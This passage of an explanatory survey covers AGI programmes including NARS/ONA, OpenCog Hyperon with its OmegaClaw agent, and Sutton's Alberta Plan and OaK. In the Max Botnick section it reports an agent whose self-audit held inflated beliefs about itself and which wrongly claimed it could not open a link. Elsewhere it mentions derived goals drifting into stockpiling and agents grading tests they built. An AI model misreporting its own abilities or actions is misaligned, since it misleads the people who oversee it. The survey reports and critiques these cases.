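- 1/log₂(1 + n), where n is the number of parts in the conclusion.

If the first three numbers are 1, 0.5 and 0.9, a conclusion with three parts, such as "robin → bird", gets a priority of 0.225, and one with seven parts gets 0.15. The formula gives higher priority to simple, well-supported conclusions related to something recent.

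A *concept* in ONA gathers the beliefs about one term. An event activates its own concept, and ONA combines the event only with beliefs from the most active concepts that share a term with it or have a link to it in time. All these priorities fade, so the system recovers after a busy period. Long-term memory also has a fixed size, and ONA ranks the concepts in it by usefulness. It divides the number of times it has used a concept by one more than the number of steps since the last use, then converts the result *r* to *r*/(*r* + 1). A concept with nine uses scores 0.75 if the last was two steps ago and 0.09 if it was 89 steps ago. ONA can therefore lose knowledge it would have needed later, as any system with finite memory can.

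### How derived goals can drift

To act, ONA learns statements of the form "if A has just happened and I do this, B will follow". Hammer (2022), in *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, explains how ONA updates the evidence for these statements. Each time B follows, the statement gains positive evidence, though less if the delay was long. Each time A occurs, ONA immediately adds a little negative evidence, which is outweighed if B follows. ONA therefore does not have to decide how long to wait before counting a prediction as a failure.

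Given the goal B, ONA looks for actions it has learned lead to B. If the conditions for one of them hold now and its expected value is above a threshold, ONA carries it out. Otherwise the missing conditions become goals, and ONA works backwards from those. A robot whose owner wants clean cups might derive the goal of running the dishwasher, and from that the goal of having detergent.

Each derived goal gets its own desire value, calculated with the deduction formula, and its own place in the queue, so it can outlast the goal it came from. If the owner washes the cups by hand, "have detergent" can stay in the queue even though the robot no longer needs detergent for the cups. If many household goals keep producing that goal, the robot might come to stockpile detergent for its own sake. Fading priorities limit this drift in ONA, because a derived goal starts with a lower priority than its parent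 and disappears unless something renews it. The mechanism that allows the drift also lets NARS form goals that nobody specified.

### What ONA learned while running

Hammer and Lofthouse tried ONA on several unrelated problems without changing its settings. In one, ONA had to remove a screw without a screwdriver, using facts people had supplied about various objects. The solution was to melt a toothbrush and reshape it. ONA consistently found it within 30 inference steps, while the older research version, OpenNARS, often needed 100,000 or more. ONA did not have to discover that plastic melts, so the test measured how well it searched the facts it had been given.

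In another test, ONA observed a user activating two switches and learned that "go to" leads to a switch and that "activate" then turns it on. It applied both actions to a third switch that it had not seen anyone use. ONA also played the bat-and-ball game Pong for 24 hours. It took less than ten seconds to learn and made 156.6 hits for every miss. OpenNARS had taken two minutes to learn and made 2.5 hits per miss in an easier version with a slower ball.

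### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

Hammer compared ONA with Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought in each situation. Both received the same input and ran ten times on each task, with 10,000 steps per run.

| Task and measure | ONA | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, hits per shot | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pong with a "stop" action, share of balls hit | 0.80 | 0.61 |
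| Pong without "stop", share of balls hit | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Simulated robot on a grid, food items collected | 91 | 87 |

Only one of the four results shows a clear difference. In the first version of Pong, the bat keeps moving after a "left" command until another command stops it, so what happens next depends on earlier actions as well as the latest one. Basic Q-learning assumes that the current situation and action are enough to predict what follows. It never learned to use "stop", while ONA did in seven of ten runs. In Hammer's Q-learner, a reward one step later also counted for only a tenth as much as an immediate one, which may have held it back in a game that requires anticipation. The grid result is best treated as a draw, because Hammer's description gives Q-learning a slight lead at the end.

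Beikmohammadi and Magnússon ran a broader comparison on standard test problems, with ten runs of 100,000 steps each. Q-learning did better at walking along a cliff edge, driving a taxi and playing Flappy Bird. ONA did better at crossing a frozen lake, especially when the ice was slippery and the agent moved in the intended direction only a third of the time. However, they used the same Q-learning settings throughout, including a learning rate of 0.7, which meant each new outcome replaced most of the previous estimate. That is a poor choice when outcomes depend largely on chance, and they acknowledge that different settings might have helped.

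The test closest to Wang's definition changed the task partway through. In *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (2021), Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues had five learners balance a pole on a moving cart. Once a learner succeeded, they reversed its left and right controls, and once it had adapted, they restored the original ones. Every learner's performance collapsed at the first reversal. Eberding and colleagues conclude that only ONA did about as well in the final phase as in the first, which suggests it had kept what it first learned. But they also report that two of the reinforcement learners met the success criterion faster after each reversal, so ONA's advantage is less clear than their conclusion implies. ONA also had only five runs, compared with 30 for most of the others, and people had simplified its input by dividing each measurement into four ranges.

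### Cameras and robots

Some practical work used street cameras. Hammer et al. describe a version of OpenNARS that worked out which parts of a scene were street and which were pavement, and reported jaywalkers and pedestrians in danger. It could do this within seconds of starting, with no training on the scene. A separate program tracked the people and vehicles, and the researchers supplied the categories of anomaly, so OpenNARS learned only the layout and events of each street.

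Work on physical robots is at an earlier stage. In 2023, a mobile robot running ONA took part in a bottle-picking experiment, using new inference rules to compare objects by measurable attributes. In its April 2025 release notes, OpenNARS announced a working demonstration that linked NARS to ROS 2, a standard software framework for robots, with picking up and placing objects still to come. At KTH, a university in Stockholm, Digital Futures' *Scavenger* project aims to build a mobile robot that collects waste and uses NARS to identify unfamiliar objects by their properties. These demonstrations and plans provide no figures to compare with those of robots trained on large datasets.

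### Scaling, perception and benchmarks

Critics doubt that NARS's method for choosing inferences would cope with a large body of knowledge. *Non-Axiomatic Term Logic* (2022), which proposes a logic derived from Wang's, calls the control algorithm of NARS "very naive" and says it has difficulty weeding out useless inferences in time. The paper suggests using reinforcement learning to train the system to choose better inferences. ONA's result on the toothbrush problem shows that better control can help enormously, but that problem involved few facts. Wang holds that demands on a mind always exceed its resources, so NARS should do what it can by combining small, justified steps. This explains why NARS can give some answer under pressure, but it does not explain why NARS would find the useful steps among millions of possible ones.

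Perception is a second difficulty, because ONA reasons about labels and cannot interpret raw images. In Hammer and Lofthouse's tests, a neural network identified the shapes that ONA answered questions about, and Hammer acknowledges that even numbers need processing before ONA can use them. Wang favours starting from a single core technique and extending it in stages, and recognises that the hard part is making the core versatile enough.

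Isaev (2025), in *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning and Causal Explorative System (NARCES)*, combines a new version of NARS with NACE, a curiosity-driven program that learns cause and effect directly from a grid of values. Isaev reports that in Minigrid, a collection of small grid worlds, NACE needed considerably less data than most leading reinforcement learning systems while earning "respectably high" rewards. The combined system also controls a robot called Explorer, so far only in simulation.

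NARS has few results on the benchmarks that other researchers use, and most of its comparisons are with simple learners on small games. Wang replies that no particular set of problems defines intelligence, and that systems designed to solve chosen problems lack generality. This is a fair objection to ranking systems by a single skill, but adaptation itself can still be measured, as the cart-and-pole experiment tried to do. It would be reasonable to ask for a larger test of that kind. Wang also acknowledges that critics find this idea of generality vague, and its results unlike human behaviour and abilities.

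Most of the work from 2026 is about making NARS easier to use. *DriftScript* offers an alternative to Narsese, whose difficult notation has discouraged programmers. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* presents a benchmark for translating reasoning problems from plain language into programs that ONA can run. The benchmark includes only problems for which ONA's answer matched the correct one, so it can measure how well a translator works but not how often ONA reasons badly. Wang's logic is also used outside NARS, as one of the reasoning methods in OmegaClaw, an agent from the OpenCog Hyperon project.

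## OpenCog Hyperon: many kinds of reasoning over one shared memory

Wang extends a single logic in stages, while Ben Goertzel thinks no single learning rule will produce a general mind and combines several methods that work on the same store of knowledge. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) traces the programme to Webmind, a late-1990s attempt to run a mind as a large population of programs spread across the internet. Its successor, Novamente, whose team included Wang, gathered everything into one central memory. Much of Novamente's code became public in 2008 under the name OpenCog. Over the next decade OpenCog proved hard to use and hard to scale. When two developers linked it to a neural network library, OpenCog was far slower than the networks. Around 2020 the team decided to rebuild it almost from scratch as Hyperon.

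Goertzel has also changed his idea of intelligence. In the early 1990s he defined it as achieving complex goals in complex environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's later definition. Weinbaum's theory of open-ended intelligence persuaded him that goals can form and dissolve as a mind reorganises itself. He wants Hyperon to pursue goals of its own as well as those people give it.

### When one method gets stuck

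Goertzel combines methods to achieve *cognitive synergy*. An abstract in *DynaPsych*, an online journal on his website, argues that a general intelligence needs several kinds of memory, including memory for facts, skills and past episodes, and that each kind needs its own way of creating knowledge. Each method on its own soon faces too many combinations to search. A reasoner with 1,000 beliefs, for example, can form almost half a million pairs in its first step. The methods must therefore help one another past these bottlenecks.

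Suppose a household robot is trying to work out why cups keep breaking. Its reasoning stalls because none of its beliefs bears on the question, so it passes the problem to a pattern-learning method. That method searches the robot's records and finds that cups break when they are stacked three high, which gives the reasoner a new premise. Reasoning can also help the pattern learner by identifying which past experiences are relevant, and a simulation can test a guess without risking real cups.

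Goertzel and colleagues reproduce tables of these relationships from a 2014 book. The tables cover eight processes, so there are 56 possible ways for one process to help another. They list a benefit for 46 and no significant direct benefit for the other ten. These are proposals, and the designers say only that they suspect the synergies are critical. Cooperation also takes time and can introduce errors, because problems have to be translated from one method's terms to another's. The obvious way to test the synergies is to compare the combined system with its best single part, giving both the same computing power.

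### One graph for facts, programs and goals

The shared memory is called the AtomSpace. Mindplex's *ELI5* (2025), a beginner's guide to Hyperon, explains its structure in three steps. An ordinary graph is a set of points with links between pairs of them, like a map of friendships. In a hypergraph, one link can join many points, so a single link can represent a whole family. In a *metagraph*, links can also join other links. "Anna thinks the cup is in the dishwasher" requires a metagraph because it connects Anna to a statement that is itself a link between the cup and the dishwasher. Hyperon calls both points and links "atoms", and each can carry numbers, such as its current importance. Facts, goals, procedures and even parts of neural networks are all meant to be stored in this one graph.

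MeTTa is the language for working with the graph. Goertzel (2021), in *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"*, describes it as Hyperon's lowest-level language of thought, in which a program is a set of rules for rewriting parts of the graph. It has only four kinds of atom: names, variables (written with a dollar sign), expressions built from other atoms, and "grounded" atoms that connect to outside code or data. A grounded atom can hold anything from a decimal number to a neural network.

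Goertzel and colleagues give an example in which the AtomSpace contains four statements. Fritz croaks. Fritz eats flies. Anything that croaks and eats flies is a frog. Anything that is a frog is green. A user then asks for something green, and MeTTa finds the answer by repeated matching:

1. The query `(green $x)` matches the last rule, so MeTTa replaces it with `(frog $x)`.
2. That matches the definition of a frog, so the query becomes "`$x` croaks and `$x` eats flies".
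3. The first half matches the fact that Fritz croaks, which sets `$x` to Fritz.
4. The second half is now a question about Fritz alone. It matches the other fact, and the answer is Fritz.

MeTTa can use the same rules to test whether Fritz is green or to find something green, whereas a function in most programming languages works only from its inputs to its output. If the user asks whether Sam is green and the AtomSpace contains nothing about Sam, MeTTa returns the unanswered question of whether Sam croaks and eats flies, rather than "false".

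The rules are atoms in the same graph as the facts, so a program can look up, add and delete its own rules, and in principle rewrite itself completely. Alexey Potapov, one of MeTTa's main developers, gives this as a reason for not writing Hyperon in Python, since the system could not reason about Python code as it does about its own knowledge.

This freedom also makes mistakes easy. One developer's program used a comma to mean a pair of items, and it broke when the team later gave the comma a special meaning in queries. A system that edits its own rules could break itself in the same way, and the more of its behaviour depends on those rules, the more damage one edit could do. Speed is also a problem, because each query may set off many others. The team is building a faster engine, which Hyperon's *About MORK (MORKL and MM2)* describes as a way to make large-scale operations on the graph practical.

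### Reasoning with base rates

Real frogs are not all green, so Hyperon must also reason with uncertain statements, which it does mainly through Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN). Like NARS, PLN gives each statement two numbers. The *strength* is the estimated probability that the statement is true, and the *confidence* is how certain that estimate is.

Unlike NARS, PLN also uses base rates for the current context, and these change the results. Suppose A stands for animals that croak, B for frogs and C for green animals. The standard formula for getting from "A is B" and "B is C" to "A is C", as Goertzel (2024) gives it in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, is

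s_AC = s_AB × s_BC + (1 − s_AB) × (s_C − s_B × s_BC)/(1 − s_B).

If half of croaking animals are frogs, 70% of frogs are green, and 10% of all animals are frogs, the first part of the formula covers the croakers that are frogs and contributes 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The second part covers the other croakers and assumes they are green as often as non-frogs in general. In a garden where 20% of all animals are green, the second part adds 0.07, so the chance that a croaking animal is green is 0.42. In a rainforest where 80% are green, it adds 0.41, and the chance is 0.76. NARS would give the same answer in both places.

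The formula assumes that croaking is unrelated to colour among frogs, and also among other animals. Goertzel calls this assumption crude. An alternative formula, which treats each concept as a circle in a space of features, gives 0.35 in both the garden and the rainforest. PLN therefore makes better use of background knowledge than NARS, but a person or some part of the system must choose the right assumption and supply the base rates. Those rates also depend on context, since cats are more common than hydrogen atoms in everyday life but not in cosmic physics.

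PLN shares NARS's difficulty in choosing which inferences to make. Goertzel and colleagues call this the biggest challenge for PLN and for every other logical reasoning system. They plan to have the system learn from its own history by solving simple problems, looking for sequences of steps that worked, generalising from these and using the results on slightly harder problems. In 2023, Nil Geisweiller, PLN's lead developer, reported that the new version could chain inferences in any direction, which the old OpenCog could not do. But it did so by brute force, and the machinery for guiding the search was still unfinished.

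### Evolution, attention and the PRIMUS design

Some knowledge is easier to find by trial and error than by reasoning. For this, Hyperon inherits MOSES, an evolutionary method, from OpenCog. MOSES searches for short programs that do a given job by scoring a population of candidates, keeping the best and building new ones from them. To predict which animals are green, it might start with programs that check size or sound and end with one that checks for croaking near water. Hyperon can then store that program in the AtomSpace, where PLN can reason about it.

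Economic Attention Networks (ECAN) manage attention by giving every atom two artificial currencies, one for short-term and one for long-term importance. Atoms that contribute to the system's current goals gain importance, and some of it spreads to the atoms they are linked to. Atoms with enough short-term importance form the *attentional focus*, which serves as working memory. Poorly chosen settings can cause what Goertzel and colleagues call obsessive-compulsiveness, in which attention stays stuck on the same few atoms, or scatter-brainedness, in which it never settles.

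The design that joins these parts is now called PRIMUS, and the 2023 overview describes an earlier version called CogPrime. CogPrime reasons about which action is likely to achieve a goal, but it also spreads importance, forms concepts and makes inferences without any particular goal. The system can create, merge and drop subgoals, but it derives them from top-level goals that people give it. Goals that don't derive from these would have to come from the undirected activity, and the design is much less specific about how.

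Hyperon would handle a question about the croaking animal behind a pond roughly as follows. A language model would turn the sentence into atoms. ECAN would raise the importance of everything linked to croaking and ponds, and PLN would reason mainly with those atoms. If PLN had no figure for how many croaking animals are frogs, MOSES could search past observations for a rule that distinguishes frogs from other croaking animals. PLN would then produce an answer such as 0.42, with a confidence value, and the language model would put it into words. The atoms that helped would gain importance and be easier to find next time.

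### OmegaClaw: a language model joined to the graph

OmegaClaw, which appeared in 2026, uses much less of this design. It is the first product of the Hyperon project that an ordinary person can chat with. Patrick Hammer, who had also developed ONA, wrote the first version after Goertzel challenged him to improve on OpenClaw, an existing agent program. OmegaClaw's control loop is only about 200 lines of MeTTa, according to Fetch.ai's guide *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*.

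On each turn, the loop gives a language model the recent conversation, relevant memories, the results of its last actions and a list of skills. The model picks a skill, such as searching the web, running a command or storing a memory, and the loop carries it out. Two of the skills do formal reasoning, one with PLN and the other with Wang's Non-Axiomatic Logic. By default, the agent can take up to 50 turns after a person's message before it goes idle, and it then wakes every ten minutes for one more turn. It keeps its memories between conversations, so it can return to an old problem without a prompt.

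In this arrangement the language model decides when to reason and what to reason about, which is nearly the reverse of Goertzel's plan. In Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a recorded debate from 2026, Goertzel said language models should be a "knowledge oracle" that plugs into a system's main cognitive loop, and not its centre. His team is gradually moving control from the language model to the AtomSpace.

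The case for the symbolic half has also become harder to make. In 2023, Goertzel and colleagues argued that language models failed badly at purely formal reasoning and that PLN could make up for it. By the 2026 debate, Goertzel was citing how good language models had become at mathematics and programming. He now puts more weight on their lack of lasting memory, their weak creativity and the fact that their networks stop changing after training. OmegaClaw's memory helps with the lack of lasting memory, but the language model at its core still does not change after its provider has trained it.

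### Max and the seven beliefs

The best-known story about OmegaClaw comes from Goertzel's *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* (2026). Max Botnick, the first OmegaClaw agent, talks with staff on an internal chat server. Hammer had asked Max to audit its beliefs about itself, and Max recorded seven. A colleague named Kevin then challenged the list, and several beliefs turned out to be inflated, none of which Max's own check had caught.

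Later, Goertzel used several language models to write a mathematical paper on why honesty usually pays for intelligent agents, and gave it to Max. Max objected that the argument assumed an agent could detect its own dishonesty. If the agent's beliefs are stored in separate compartments, each compartment may contain too little information to reveal a contradiction. Max cited the audit as evidence and proposed regular checks across compartments that would run whether or not the agent suspected a problem.

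Goertzel agreed and added a theorem that gives an upper limit on an agent's total dishonesty. The formula for that limit has λθ − B in the denominator, where λ is the penalty for dishonesty, θ is the share of hidden faults that the checks expose, and B reflects the burden of honest repair. If θ is zero, the denominator cannot be positive, so the theorem guarantees no limit, however large the penalty. Max replied that this matched its experience and estimated θ as 2/7. With that value, the penalty would have to be more than 3.5 times B for the limit to hold.

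Goertzel repeats two conflicting figures without reconciling them. Max first wrote that five of the seven beliefs were inflated and that the outside challenge had exposed them, but according to the later message, Kevin had caught two of seven. The estimate of θ as 2/7 is also doubtful, because it is a share of all the beliefs, including sound ones, when it should be a share of the faults. θ would be 0.4 if Kevin found two of the five inflated beliefs, and 1 if Kevin found all five.

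When Goertzel followed up a few days later, Max replied that it had built the new checks but that they were not yet running in its continuous loop. This is more modest than the claim in the article's subtitle that the agent "reprogrammed itself accordingly". Max had also insisted at the start of the conversation that it could not open a link that it later opened.

Max's objection to the paper was good, and an agent that can connect a theorem to records of its past mistakes could be useful. But this is one conversation, reported by the agent's developer, and a language model could produce much of it without a symbolic memory. To find out what Hyperon added, someone would have to give the same paper and records to the language model alone.

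### Adding one mechanism at a time

Goertzel proposed a more systematic method in August 2026. At that year's AGI conference in San Francisco, many people told him they were asking groups of AI agents to turn a stack of research papers into an AGI. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, he argues that this will not work if the agents combine dozens of components at once. Any component that works in a small test needs a lot of adjustment to work at scale, and adjusting them all together is intractable.

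He would start with a group of OmegaClaw agents and measure its abilities. The agents would then add one mechanism, such as a new way of allocating attention, and compare the new version with the old under the same conditions. After tuning the mechanism, they would adopt it, set it aside for later or reject it, and move on to the next. People would choose the direction, set the limits and help when the agents got stuck.

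The comparisons would use ten environments, including a maze, an artificial ecology, a garden for robots, a software repository, a virtual science laboratory and a place to practise mathematical proofs. Other environments would test cooperation, self-knowledge and the transfer of skills. Some trials would measure whether a new version immediately makes better decisions. Others would give two versions the same series of experiences and compare how fast they learn and how much they forget, which is a closer test of what an open-ended system needs.

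Goertzel also wants to check the tests themselves. Designers would write narrow programs for each task to confirm that it was neither trivial nor impossible, and build deliberately bad agents to confirm that they scored badly. If an agent got lost in the maze, researchers could give it a perfect map to see whether the fault lay in its mapping or, if it stayed lost, in its planning.

He lists results that would not be enough to count as progress:

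- more messages, subtasks or internal activity;
- one impressive demonstration, or a win on one narrow benchmark;
- a higher score that came from leaked test answers or from breaking the rules;
- a busy module with no measurable effect on the outcome;
- a gain that vanishes when the random seed, the format or the conditions change a little;
- a better average that hides catastrophic failures or extra rescue work by people.

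The Max episode does not meet these standards. Goertzel would be more impressed if the system's weakest abilities improved, and if the gains held up on unfamiliar problems and disappeared when the new mechanism was removed.

One objection is that intelligence might emerge only when all the parts are present, so that a system with twenty mechanisms would lose it if any one were removed. Goertzel replies that a good component should still help on some measures by itself, even if its full benefit comes later. That is plausible for memory or planning, but less certain for a mechanism whose purpose is to help other mechanisms, and cognitive synergy implies that there are many of those. Goertzel would test small groups of mechanisms in every combination. This takes eight versions for three mechanisms but more than a million for twenty, so the method could miss the large combinations he hopes for.

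The larger problem is that the suite does not exist yet. Goertzel admits this, and says that agents improving their successors has yet to be demonstrated. He also expects the agents to build the environments that will test them, which creates a conflict of interest. Hidden problems and outside comparisons would limit it, but the people and programs behind the system would still have chosen the tasks.

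### Sophia and the robots

Goertzel's group has long wanted its systems to learn through a body. *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues, 2011) proposed synergy as a possible foundation for advanced AGI and applied the idea to controlling animated characters and robots. One early plan was for a small Hanson Robotics robot to play with blocks and talk about its play, as a preschool child might.

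The most famous result of the connection with Hanson Robotics is Sophia, a robot with a realistic human face. Goertzel worked on it with the company's founder, David Hanson. He says that Sophia ran several interesting AI subsystems but was less savvy and self-aware than it appeared. He recalls taking great pains to explain this, but says many people still believed the robot was as human as it looked. Sophia is therefore better evidence of how a face and fluent talk affect an audience than of general intelligence. Goertzel tells the story to show that he is being careful about Max, but it is also a reason to be careful about his feeling that there is "a there there" when he talks to Max.

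In Goertzel and colleagues' 2023 plan for robots, symbolic programs written in MeTTa would plan a task and neural networks would produce the movements. The networks would need access to the whole plan, because each movement depends on what comes next. For example, a robot about to pour from a jug should take it by the handle, while one that is only moving the jug can grip it anywhere. The team named Hanson Robotics as one of its partners on this work. Its prototypes at that point were simpler, and included agents in the video game Minecraft and a program that played Pong.

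The proposed test suite includes RoboGarden, an environment for robots. Researchers would keep the low-level motor controller fixed and change only the reasoning above it, so that they could isolate what Hyperon contributes and not mistake a clumsy grip for a bad plan. However, this would leave out much of what makes robots hard to control, including the coordination between plan and movement that the 2023 design depends on.

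### Decades of design and few measurements

Critics can point out that Goertzel has been designing minds since the early 1990s and has little measured performance to show for it. For Novamente, he and his colleagues report practical results limited to research papers and some narrow uses in language processing and signal analysis. For Hyperon, they mostly describe software, prototypes and plans. Goertzel himself once warned that he had seen AGI researchers set out to create the ideal programming language and discover thirty years later that they had done little else. He says MeTTa is different because his team had already built several prototypes and knew what it needed from a language.

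In the 2026 debate, Liron Shapira recalled a 2007 talk in which Goertzel had said AGI was possible within ten years. Goertzel replied that the talk was titled "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try", and that humanity had not tried. He said money and talent arrived only after ChatGPT had impressed the people who controlled them. Shapira accepted the point.

The reply explains why nobody had built AGI by 2017, but it explains the lack of smaller results less convincingly. Two methods and a modest task would be enough to test cognitive synergy by showing whether the methods do better together than apart. That doesn't require a trillion-dollar company, and ONA's developer managed comparisons of that size with a small system. Goertzel can fairly answer that some methods look unimpressive until they have enough computing power, as neural networks once did. But a developer can still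 measure whether a small system improves as it grows, and the August 2026 plan is partly an admission that the programme needs such measurements. Goertzel said then that he expected a striking rise in capability over the next three to twelve months.

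## The Alberta Plan and OaK: learning everything from experience

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, would build almost nothing about the world into an agent, whereas Goertzel's team builds many kinds of reasoning into Hyperon. Sutton thinks designers should supply a general way of learning, and the machine should learn everything else from its own experience while it runs. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that researchers keep putting human knowledge into their systems, while methods that exploit more computing power, such as search and learning, keep overtaking them. Ideally, then, an agent would be limited only by its computer's power.

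In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) turned this position into a twelve-step programme for the next five to ten years. Their agent learns from its observations, actions and rewards, without prepared training sets, human help or access to the inner workings of its environment. It has no training phase. If it learns or plans at all, it does so on every time step, a principle they call *temporal uniformity*.

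Planning takes time, so the agent also needs a policy that reacts at once. A household robot might hold a glass still while it works out in the background where to put it. People choose the reward, which defines the agent's ultimate goal, but the agent sets its own intermediate goals. The later steps of the Alberta Plan are largely about how it should do so.

### A world bigger than the agent

AlphaFold's makers could stop training it because proteins fold the same way every year. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed think most problems are different. Their *big world hypothesis* is that the world is so much more complex than any agent that no agent can hold a complete and correct account of it. One reason is that the world contains other agents. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview by an investor in their company, Javed points out that the two largest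 AI systems in existence could not fully model each other because they are equally complex.

The agent must therefore rely on approximations, and the best approximation depends on where it is. Suppose a robot has room in its memory for only one number describing how slippery the floor is. The true figure is 0.2 on the carpet and 0.8 on the kitchen tiles. If the number has to stay fixed, the best choice is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.3 on both floors. A robot that keeps relearning the number will be wrong for a few steps after it enters each room and nearly right after that, so it benefits from continuing to learn even though neither floor changes. Storing a second number would solve this problem, but if the hypothesis is right, the agent will never have enough memory to store a separate number for every situation in the world.

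*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) argues that four foundations of standard reinforcement learning work against continual learning. One is the focus on optimal policies, since an agent that has found the best policy has no reason to keep learning.

Some commercial systems already learn after release. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers update it with user feedback every 1.5 to 2 hours. With this method, it made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Lyft's system for matching drivers with passengers also learns from each outcome, and brings in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Both systems are narrow, and Cursor pools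 data from many users for each update. Javed wants an agent that can learn from a single stream of experience, so that one person could teach their own copy something new.

### From a feature to a plan

OaK ("Options and Knowledge") is Sutton's design for the whole agent and the eleventh step of the Alberta Plan. An *option* is a way of behaving plus a rule for when to stop, such as "walk towards the kitchen and stop at the door". The agent can treat it as one large action. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, a summary of a talk by Sutton, lists five stages by which the agent creates such abstractions: it constructs a feature, makes attaining that feature a subtask, learns an option that attains it, learns a model of what the option leads to, and plans with the model.

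In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Sutton, Machado and colleagues tried the last four stages in a small simulated world of 72 squares, which form two rooms joined by a single hallway square. The agent starts in one room and earns +1 for reaching a goal in the other. Each step on a patch between the start and the hallway earns −1. Each step of delay reduces the value of a later reward by 1%. The best route goes around the patch, takes 18 steps and is worth 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843.

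A *feature* is a number that the agent computes from its situation. The feature here is 1 when the agent is in the hallway and 0 everywhere else. The researchers supplied this feature and chose it as the target, but a complete OaK agent would have to create its own features and choose its own targets.

The subtask is to reach the hallway without losing sight of the original reward. On the way, the agent still counts every reward and penalty of the main task. When it stops in a situation *s*, it also receives a stopping value:

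z(s) = v(s) + (w̄ − w) × x(s).

Here v(s) is the agent's current estimate of the reward still to come in the main task, x(s) is the feature, and w is the feature's current weight in that estimate. The designers replace w with a more optimistic weight, w̄ = 1. So before the agent has learned anything about the goal, stopping in the hallway is worth 1 and stopping in any other square is worth 0.

The agent's path depends on the size of this bonus. With a bonus weight of 1, a single penalty would cancel the whole benefit of reaching the hallway, so the agent learned to go around the patch. With a weight of 100, each step of delay lost the agent almost as much reward as a penalty, so it took the shortest path, through the patch. In NARS, a derived goal can outlast the goal it came from. OaK's subtasks are safer in this respect because they include the original reward, but a large enough bonus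 can still outweigh it.

The agent learned its option while wandering at random, choosing each of the four directions equally often. It did not have to follow the option to learn it, so an agent can learn several options at once from one stretch of wandering. The option ended whenever the stopping value was at least as high as the estimated value of carrying on. The agent learned to go around the patch to the hallway. In the second room, it returned to the hallway from nearby squares but went directly to the goal from squares closer to the goal.

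The model predicts how much reward the option will collect and where it will end, with a discount for the time taken. From the start state, the option collects no reward and reaches the hallway in 12 steps, so its discount is 0.99¹², or 0.886. The agent refined this model over 50,000 random steps, although about 20,000 were enough for nearly optimal planning.

To plan, the agent picks a square *s*, imagines each action and option *o* from there, and keeps the best result:

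V(s) ← the largest value of r(s, o) + Σ p(s′|s, o) × V(s′).

V is the planned value of a square, r is the predicted reward on the way, and p is the discounted chance of ending in square s′. Once the agent knows that the hallway is worth 0.951, one calculation gives the starting square its correct value, 0.886 × 0.951 = 0.843. With single steps alone, the agent would have to work that value back through every square in between.

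Planning with this option was much faster than planning with single steps, but an option for the shortest path to the hallway made planning slower than having no option. The agent had to consider five choices instead of four at each update, and the extra one was rarely part of a good route.

OaK therefore needs a way to judge its abstractions. If a model never helps with planning, the agent should delete it, along with its option and subtask, and use the space for a new feature. The household robot might start with the feature "hand on the cupboard handle", learn to open cupboards, and later drop a subtask about touching the curtains because it never helped with planning. Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski also want the agent to combine options, so that it could reach for a cup while backing away from the stove. If new features kept producing new kinds of subtask, OaK would be solving what Sigaud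 and colleagues call a second-order problem.

Sutton and colleagues also tried a larger grid with four rooms, in which the agent moved in its chosen direction only two-thirds of the time. They compared options for reaching the hallways with options from three other methods, and the hallway options gave the fastest planning. But planning with single steps alone eventually reached a slightly higher estimated value than planning with any of the options. The difference may not be significant, because several of the estimates were higher than the best possible value. The experiment supports the claim that good options save planning time, but it gives no evidence that they lead to better final plans. It also leaves open whether an agent could find good options if nobody had pointed out the hallways.

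### A step size for every weight

An OaK agent has to learn new things without damaging what it already knows. Part of Sutton's answer is to control how much each part of the agent changes after an error. The Alberta Plan begins with the simplest case, in which a prediction y is a weighted sum of inputs x. After seeing the right answer y*, the agent adjusts each weight:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ × (y* − y) × xᵢ.

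The *step size* αᵢ determines how far weight i moves. In many systems, an expert chooses one step size for all the weights. Sutton wants each weight to have its own, which the agent tunes as it learns.

Suppose a robot predicts how long the dishwasher will run from two inputs: whether the dishes are very dirty and whether the radio is on. Both inputs are 1, and the prediction is ten minutes too short. With a shared step size of 0.1, the robot adds one minute to each weight, so it attributes part of the error to the radio. With step sizes of 0.3 for dirt and 0.001 for the radio, it adds three minutes to the first weight and less than a second to the second. It could learn these step sizes by raising a weight's step size when successive corrections to that weight tend to agree and lowering it when they cancel out.

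Sutton expects most weights in a large network to end up with tiny step sizes, so that a new example changes only the parts of the network relevant to it. Javed says the method could not simply be added to an existing network, because a network would have to learn the step sizes along with its knowledge from the start.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

A network that keeps learning can suffer from *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites old skills, or from *loss of plasticity*, in which it becomes less able to learn anything new. A robot that has lost plasticity might still fold towels perfectly but never learn to use a new dishwasher.

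Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the second failure in several settings in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. In one, they turned ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of small tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. With 1,000 kinds of object, there are almost half a million possible pairs. The network trained on 1,200 pictures for each task, was tested on 200 others, and then moved on to a new pair. The tasks did not get harder on average, so a falling score meant that the network was getting worse at learning.

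On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers, or worse. This pattern appeared with many designs and settings, and the main results were averaged over 30 runs.

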